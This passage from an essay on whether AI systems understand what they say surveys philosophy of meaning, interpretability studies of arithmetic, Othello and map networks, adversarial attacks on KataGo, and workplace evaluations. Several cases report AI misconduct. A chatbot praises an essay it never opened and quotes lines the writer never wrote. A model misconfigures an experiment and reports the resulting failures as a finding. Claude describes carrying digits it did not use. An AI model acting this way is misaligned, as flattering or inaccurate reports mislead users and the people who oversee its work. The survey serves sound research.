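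They think training a model to predict tokens gives it no such intentions, so there is no fact about what it means by "bat". They say readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, as we would if an ant happened to leave a trail that looked like Sita's sentence. They accept that people learn true things this way. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, it is sensible to think of the animal.

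Part of their evidence is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever the word means, but this is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić explain that later steps take the surrounding words into account, so the same word ends up with different encodings in different sentences. For example, "racket" is encoded differently near "tennis" than near "noise".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the library view. They describe a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but gives them very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same parameters and give the same replies as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical patterns, not to meaning. But a photocopier would also print the same marks in both communities, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. The example does show that the meaning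 of a model's words depends on the people whose text it learned from, just as the meaning of an adding machine's "7" depends on its users.

Stone and Stojnić agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbots probably lack the relevant intentions, but they deny that words need them. People often say words they didn't intend, such as "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". Suppose a doctor means to remind a child about a school test but accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić think words get their meaning from their history of use in a community and from the way a speaker, or a model, produces them. They add that we couldn't call a chatbot's statement false if it had no meaning.

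They describe meaning as a "low bar" and leave open whether Claude itself means anything by its sentences. So a reader could accept their whole argument and still agree with Searle that the model understands nothing.

Other recent work disagrees about how much separates models from people. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both machines and brains. On that view, any reason to attribute a model's meanings to its authors would apply equally to our own thoughts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models acquire their representations by predicting text, and that theories tying meaning to the outside world require something else, such as bodily action or taking part in a community.

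### The people who judge the answers

Raters judge the model's own answers, so they seem closer to being its authors than people who wrote web pages years earlier. Lederman and Mahowald report that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think a model's words connect with the world mainly because human trainers, including raters, hold it to a standard of truth.

Raters don't always apply that standard. According to Stone and Stojnić, people without expert knowledge often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake to one that disappoints the user. Stone and Stojnić describe a 2025 case in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it a link to one, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" without opening it. Later it quoted lines she had never written.

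It is hard to find anyone who meant the model's praise for an essay it hadn't read. The raters had presumably preferred warm answers in other conversations and had never seen the essay. Other people had used the same words to describe other work, and the engineers surely didn't want the model to review unread essays.

Raters who know the subject can recognise a good answer they couldn't produce themselves. People who write the answers to test questions know more, since they have at least the final result. But someone who records that the answer to a problem is 391 needn't know how the model will reach it. Like an examination board, they set the standard the answers have to meet.

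### Training without a supplied solution

On some checkable tasks, nobody supplies even the final answer. Suppose an engineer asks a model to make a program run twice as fast without changing its outputs. A verifier can time both versions and compare their outputs. The engineer doesn't need to know how to speed the program up, or whether it is possible. If the model succeeds, training strengthens whatever led to the success.

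Training with a verifier takes the raters out of the process and leaves the engineers with only the choice of task. It weakens the writers' claim to authorship but doesn't remove it. The model learned to write code from people's code, and most of the methods it tries will be ones that people have described. But the verifier rewards whatever works, which might be a rare method or one that nobody has written down.

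Dretske thought that an animal's internal states could come to mean something through learning, without anyone assigning them a meaning. Training a model on tasks whose answers can be checked is closer to this kind of learning than anything that happens to a hand-written program, although people still choose what to reward.

Such training also supplies some of what the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller imagined a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run, and argued that it could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a model able to interpret these tests could learn some of the meaning. A model that runs its own code gets much more of the same kind of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file, can no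 longer open it, and so gets feedback on its use of the words "file" and "delete". They add that this feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its parameters only if engineers use it for further training. The model also learns much more about files than about hamburgers from it.

Block's test therefore gives different results for different answers from the same model. When a chatbot says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, it repeats an answer that countless people have already given. But nobody had thought of the faster method for 3SUM before Claude found it. Most answers fall between these. For example, a child might ask why a carried 1 is worth ten and want the explanation in terms of football stickers. Many writers have explained carrying, but perhaps none with stickers. Unlike the carrying program, a trained model has no single person or group who is the author of all its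 answers.

### Code that a model wrote

Trained models now write programs, so we can also ask who understands that code. Naur thought that programmers gain a theory of a program by building it, and so know why each part is there. An engineer who asks a model for a program decides the program's purpose, but the model determines most of the details.

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program that totals shop bills, and all the test bills come to less than £1,000. The model writes an adder that handles only three digits, and it passes every test. Later a bill comes to exactly £1,000, and the program prints 000. An engineer who had read the code closely would know at once that it stops after three columns, but one who had only run the tests would know little more about the cause than a stranger.

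Engineers who get most of their code from a model may not have time to read all of it closely. They could still understand the overall design, as an architect understands a building without knowing how each wire runs. That understanding is enough for some changes, but not for finding out why the total came to 000.

The model might be able to explain the three columns while it is still working on the program. In a new session with no record of that work, it has to start from the code, and Naur thought nobody could recover a program's theory from code alone. If he was right, and the engineer never had the theory either, the program has been what Naur called dead since soon after it was written, even if it has never made an error.

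## What is found inside trained models that give correct answers

We can't tell from the trained adder's perfect record how it gets its sums right, which is what matters on Block's view. With a hand-written program, we could read the code to find out. A trained model has only parameters, but researchers can watch the numbers inside it as it works, change some of them, and see what happens to its answers. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

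*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small, real network that comes close to the imaginary adder. It learned ordinary addition and made about one error in a million sums. It had a separate part for each awkward case, and the parts shared intermediate results. An obvious awkward case is a carry that has to pass through a row of nines, as in 4,997 + 5. This design sounds more like carrying digits than looking up answers in a table.

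### From memorising to rotating

Researchers know most about how networks do a simpler kind of addition, the kind we do on a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained the main network repeatedly on 30 per cent of these sums and tested it on the rest.

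The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By then the network represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

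1. Each hour takes up 360 ÷ 7, or about 51.4 degrees. So 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees.
2. Turning through both angles gives 462.9 degrees. A full turn makes no difference, so this is the same position as 102.9 degrees, which is hour 2.
3. Each possible answer gets a score for how close it is to that position. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90. The highest score wins.

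The method has no step for subtracting 7, because going round the circle does that automatically.

The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It finds the cosine of the sum with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43), which is −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine.

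On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so a number next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once, where each hour is a turn 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. That neighbouring number scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on them. If all five circles count equally, its total is about −2, compared with 5 for the right answer.

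### Testing the explanation

It is easy to find patterns in thousands of numbers, so the researchers also tested their explanation by changing the network. In its main layer, 433 of the 512 units closely followed simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing those units' values with the formulas' values did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five circles from the final scores made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five circles cut the error by 70 per cent, so the rest of the network's computation was making its predictions slightly worse.

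The researchers then used the circles to work out what had happened during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the sums it was trained on and did not use the circles. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on the circles increasingly, even for sums it had already memorised, but its answers to unseen sums were still poor. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The training procedure penalised large parameters, and the circles needed smaller ones than the memorised answers did. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

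From early in training, the network answered every training sum correctly, while the way it produced those answers changed completely. Testing it on only those sums would not have revealed the change. Block had to imagine two systems that gave the same answers in different ways, but this single network did both, a few thousand training passes apart.

The people who trained the network understood clock addition, but they had not put this method into it and had to work hard to find the method. Other training settings can produce other methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract method that they share. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the circles arise from random starting parameters and why the network generalises so long after it memorises.

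### Arithmetic inside language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods are messier. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four of these models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). In the model they examined most closely, about 200 units in each of 16 layers carried out most of the computation for each arithmetical operation, and 91 per cent of these units followed a rule of thumb that a person could recognise.

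For example, when the model works out 226 − 68, one unit responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and another might respond because the first number is even. Each response slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither a proper algorithm nor memorisation of the answers.

They checked this by switching off all the units that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on sums that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. The model still got some of these sums right, partly because other rules favoured the right answer. On average, slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they did less to raise the right answer's score.

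The models in this study read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily work through its digits, which limits any comparison with schoolchildren. The researchers accept that models reading one digit at a time might use a different method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something much more orderly, though two of their three models were among the four in the earlier study. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The best got 98 per cent right and the other two about 80 per cent, so none was error-free. Inside the models, numbers lay along a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. A number's height showed its size, and its angle showed its place in a repeating cycle. There were four cycles, of length 2, 5, 10 and 100. On this account, the models add by rotating, much as the clock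 network does. For 36 + 59, the positions would be:

| Length of cycle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The cycle of 100 puts the sum at about 95 but hardly separates 95 from 94 or 96. The shorter cycles separate them easily.

To test this, the researchers gave a model an addition problem, replaced its internal state for the first number with the helix position of a different number, and checked whether the answer moved towards the sum for the new number. The replacement worked almost as well as copying in the model's own state for the new number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the researchers could not find exactly where the models combine two positions into one, and they think rotation may be only one of several methods the models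 use.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it could also be detecting a position on the cycle of 10. Nikankin and colleagues see the cycles as only part of a larger collection of rules. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of work by the company Goodfire, supports the more orderly account. It describes a language model that adds by rotating circles and seems to use the same mechanism for tasks other than arithmetic. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

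### The model's own account of 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, worked out which parts influenced which, and then tested their findings on the original model.

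"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two processes that run side by side when a language model adds 36 and 59. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has memorised, as many people have, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, and the model prints 95.

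When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced its answer in that conversation as well and found the same two processes, with no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but that no text showed it how to do them internally.

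The model's account misdescribes how it added 36 and 59, but it correctly explains why the sum is 95. So the model may have some understanding of why its answer is right without knowing how it got there. People can be in a similar position, like the chicken-sexers who can't say how they tell male chicks from female ones. This is a problem for anyone who examines a model by asking it to explain itself, as Turing's examiner does, because a good explanation shows that the model can justify its answer, not that it reached the answer that way.

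Another finding supports the view that the model itself understands addition. The part that adds a 6 and a 9 also became active in text that contained no written sums. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 part with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The 6-and-9 part was also active when the model had to predict the end time of an observation in an astronomical table. The observation had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

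This is some of the range that Ryle looked for and a calculator lacks. It is hard to see how a system could have it without some understanding of addition, in the sense of ability, even if it does not carry digits.

Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. In 2025 a person needed a few hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. We therefore learn most from these studies about small or old models doing easy sums, where few people need the machine's answer, and very little about the models that now produce new mathematics.

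### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change several discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which player owns a square.

In a study that Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves very reliably, even when the researchers left out of its training every game with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, which it therefore could not have memorised.

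Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends calling out their moves in a board game. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves itself. Someone looks at its perch and finds seeds of two kinds laid out like the current board. If they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li's team trained a second program called a probe to work out the contents of each square from the numbers inside the network. The best probes were wrong about as few as 1.7 per cent of squares. However, these probes were fairly complex, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that such a probe worked out the board itself from information about the moves, even if the network had not.

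Later work by Nanda's group made this explanation much less likely. When the group asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, a very simple probe could read the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the probe was more than 99 per cent accurate from the fourth layer onwards. It only multiplies the network's numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, so it is hard to see how it could work out Othello's captures by itself.

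Both groups also changed the board inside the network, for example by switching the colour of a disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the changed board but not on the real one, so it used its internal board to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they all formed similar internal boards.

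This network provides more evidence than right answers alone could, because it learned from a list of symbols and formed an internal board that matches the situation they describe. But that situation is very simple, with 64 squares, three possible states for each, and nothing hidden. The network also relied less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts such as favouring edge squares were then good enough. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) places Othello between clock addition and ordinary language, where the range of situations has no such limit.

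### Kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common idea that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of connection inside a model:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers turned it up to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."
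- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts in ways that match the facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. The facts can also change, as they do on the Othello board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a list of cases with a compact method that covers them all. Their main example is the clock network.

This scheme lets us ask what a model understands and how well, instead of whether it understands at all. It also gives researchers something to look for, which Block's "richness" did not. But Searle would object that the man in the Chinese room could do all the clock network's multiplications by hand, rotations included, and never know that he was adding. If handling symbols is not enough for understanding, describing in detail how a machine handles them won't change that.

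Beckmann and Queloz take an argument from Mollo and Millière that partly explains how a model's internal states could be about things in the world. Training keeps whatever reduces a model's errors, so it gives the model's internal states functions, much as natural selection gave hearts theirs. A state with a function can fail to perform it. If the function of the bridge feature is to stand for the bridge, then it was in error when it made Claude describe itself as a bridge. So the feature may be about the bridge without anyone interpreting it that way.

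This answer works better for some models than for others. The clock network handles only 113 symbols, and its circles would fit a roulette wheel with 113 pockets just as well as numbers. Nothing in its training connects the symbols with counting, so Searle seems right about this network. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same 6-and-9 part for sums, publication dates and observation times. It is much harder to find another reading that fits all three, so its symbols are more plausibly about numbers. This doesn't show that the model is conscious or has the causal powers Searle thinks brains have, and he would still deny that it understands.

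A narrower objection is that using a principle is not the same as grasping it. Beckmann and Queloz say that the clock network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, including the abilities on Alison Hills's list, because it gets new sums right. But Hills also requires people to follow explanations and give their own, and the clock network can only print a number. Rotation works because a full turn leaves you where you started. The network uses this fact but cannot state it or detect a mistake in someone else's use of it. Likewise, the carrying program has no information about why a carried 1 is worth ten. The network's method generalises, but this is closer to ability than to understanding of reasons.

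Other critics say that language models fall short because they rely on a patchwork of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz share part of this worry, calling a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some close to understanding and others just memorised text. A bad mechanism can win out over a good one. For example, researchers found a part of a model that correctly detected whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other parts that responded to the subject matter often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were silly.

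However, people also use a mixture of methods for arithmetic. Someone who adds by carrying still has to remember that 8 and 6 make 14, and may take a shortcut when a number is close to 100. Many people check a bill by estimating the total and checking its last digit, which is close to what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Brain injury can damage a person's recall of sums but spare the methods. Even the carrying program is partly a table, with 200 entries. So using a mixture can't by itself rule out understanding, or hardly anyone would understand addition.

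Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference between people and language models is that people can notice when a shortcut is unreliable and override it, and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Language models seem to have little central control of this kind, so we can't tell from a correct answer alone which mechanism produced it. Researchers can sometimes separate the mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues identified parameters that mattered only for particular inputs and removed them. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it could still do most of its logical reasoning.

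## What happens outside the problems a system gets right

Researchers have looked closely inside only small or old models doing easy tasks. For larger systems, most of the evidence about understanding still comes from what they do when the problem changes. Teachers rely on the same kind of evidence. Skemp's pupils could find the area of every rectangle in the exercise, but their answer for a field measured in centimetres and yards showed that they knew only the rule.

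Changing the problem helps test understanding because a system can often score well without understanding anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

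Real tests have had similar gaps. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test of reasoning on which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. One item argued that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be allowed to vote, and the model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Other researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

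A score is therefore evidence of understanding only if we have ruled out the ways of getting it without understanding. We seldom have to do this with people, because they don't normally prepare for a test by learning which answers tend to contain "not". With a machine, we have to find those ways and change the problem so that they stop working.

### A ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human when it looks ahead through enough possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but this attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's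 network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new attacker. This one lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million continuations per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent.

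The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and several other programs that are stronger than any person.

KataGo's developer has since added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer trained KataGo on that attack too, but a different attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56 per cent against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations per move. The extra training has lowered the attackers' win rates but has not removed the weakness. According to the paper, a person can easily handle all these shapes correctly.

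KataGo evidently lacks the general grasp that amateurs have of when a group of stones is in danger. But we can't tell from its defeats what it has instead. It can't be looking up its moves, since Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and something must explain how it beats professionals in ordinary games. It was also never error-free, because nobody can calculate perfect play in Go.

### Routes through Manhattan

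Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned journeys between points in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as north, north-east, east, and trained three networks to predict the next direction without giving them a map. They trained one on shortest routes, another on slightly varied shortest routes, and the third on random journeys. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of starting points and destinations 97 per cent of the time.

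The researchers then tested whether the networks behaved as if they had a map. Two different routes that have reached the same corner and have the same destination can continue in exactly the same ways. The network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50 out of 1 for recognising this, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

They also tested detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. When they replaced one turn in a hundred, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced one in ten, it fell to 8 per cent. Detours affected the network trained on random wanderings much less, and it still produced valid journeys 74 per cent of the time when they replaced three turns in four.

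Finally, they tried to draw the map that this third network's routes implied. The result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map and drew a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

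Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random wanderings and found a very good map. They could identify the taxi's intersection from the network's internal state, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also edited this state so that it placed the taxi at a different corner next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new corner in 93 per cent of 200 trials, whereas it never did so without the edit.

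They traced the failures to the network losing track of its location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns. Its training almost never included long journeys that are still far from the destination. On these journeys, the pattern for the current corner grows faint and the network may confuse it with another. In all 146 pairs of test routes they examined with shared corners, the network had correctly registered the corner, including the 94 pairs on which it failed the test. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for the correct corner, the share of test journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

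So the 2024 conclusion was too strong for this network, which resembled someone who has an accurate map but sometimes misjudges where they are on it. However, strengthening the pattern raised its success on detours only from 63 to 72 per cent, so other problems remain. The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measure of map quality. Only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections met the 90 per cent standard, even though one of these networks had found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

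In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed everyone's place. They then tested whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" both allow only the same single arrangement, so any further statement that fits one set of clues must fit the other. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on this test, so its perfect score on a narrow class of puzzles did not carry over to a closely related task.

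### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that he could also apply to problems that didn't involve planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns a law like Newton's.

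Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network on the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then trained the network on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers used a program to search for formulas that fit the network's predicted forces in five groups of solar systems. It found a different formula for each group. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass and did not include distance.

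As a control, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions every time, so the sample of forces was sufficient. They also ran a small test on three language models whose training data certainly covered gravity (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

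In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the network's failure to how it received its data. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol. The network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

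They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, its internal state recorded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998 out of 1) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, which are all that Newton's laws require over short time steps, it recorded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Yet the network with the longer memory predicted orbits better, so judging the two by their predictions would have favored the one that fitted curves over the one that computed the force.

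This doesn't show that the second network had Newton's understanding. Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, and they looked only for quantities they already had in mind. They speculate that a network that represents forces will perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

The 2025 study does contain some evidence that learning carries over to new tasks. Its researchers trained a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello to say which player had more discs. It reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without the earlier training. When the researchers trained Othello networks to reproduce the whole board, the boards they produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often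 recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

### Definitions and their use

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* applies the idea of a changed problem to concepts. Its title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly fronts with nothing behind them. The researchers asked seven language models to define 32 concepts, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models questions that required using the same concepts to classify, produce or edit examples, and counted how often a model failed on concepts it had defined correctly. This "potemkin rate" was high for every model and in every subject area they tested. One such failure would be to explain an alternating rhyme scheme correctly and then write a third line that doesn't rhyme with the first.

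People also misapply concepts they can define, so one such mistake proves little. But a student who gives a good definition has usually had to think about what it means, whereas a language model has read many definitions of any common concept. A model's correct definition is therefore weak evidence that it can use the concept, and examiners need other questions to test that.

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose five levels of such questions for testing whether a person or a model understands an algorithm. They illustrate the levels with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15 the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3, the last one before 0. The first three levels require the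 answer, the steps and a program that carries them out. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could do all three.

Their fourth level covers why the method behaves as it does. For example, an examiner could ask which number below 55 makes the method take the most steps when paired with 55. The answer is 34, because each number then goes into the previous one only once until the last division, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible (55, 34, 21, 13 and so on). The fifth level covers what would change if the numbers or the method were different. A script for Euclid's method can't answer either kind of question. A language model might have memorised the answer 34, since textbooks often discuss this case, so an examiner would also have to make up questions that no textbook contains.

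### Epoch AI's own work

A more demanding way to test transfer is to give models the work that people do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this with its own staff's tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the first round, in October 2026, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

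Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. They say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

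Epoch repeated the comparison in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Even the best benchmark results therefore did not show that a model could do this less tidy work to that standard.

Poor work doesn't always indicate poor understanding. A skilled designer from another organisation might also miss Epoch's house style, and Epoch's staff both set the standard and judged the results. The misread pilot experiment is stronger evidence, because someone who understood the set-up would have suspected the limit first. But human researchers make this mistake too, and one example can't show how often the models do.

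### How much a failure shows

Defenders of the machines can say that people also fail outside the problems they usually face. Karpov and Kasparov could not win with a queen against a rook, and nobody concluded that they did not understand chess. But that ending is hard for everyone, while amateurs can deal with the ring of stones that defeats KataGo. We would worry about a pupil who solved hard problems and then failed an easy one, but what counts as easy depends on who is answering. KataGo's developer could build a test from positions that KataGo handles well and every professional gets wrong, and this would not show that professionals don't understand Go.

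Another reply is that these results go out of date. The Remote Labor Index counts how often an AI system completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result was 2.5 per cent when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. That is much better evidence of transfer than a high score on familiar questions. Epoch removed a chart-making task from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

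Someone who predicts that models will never pass a particular test therefore risks being wrong. But passing an old test is weaker evidence of understanding than passing a new one, because developers may have trained the model on similar problems. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a pupil to the test. For example, after each round of training on known attacks, KataGo was still vulnerable to a new one.

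The best reply is that a failure shows where an ability stops, not that the ability is missing. The taxi network that learned from random wanderings had an accurate map and used it, but lost its place on long journeys. It would be wrong to say simply that it understood Manhattan's streets or that it didn't. The shortest-route network is different because it performed impressively but had little of the map.

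### A system with no failures

KataGo's record looked secure until someone trained a program to search for its weaknesses, so a system with no known failures may just not have been tested hard enough. But suppose a system really never fails on any problem in any subject, even when asked to explain an answer or find someone else's mistake.

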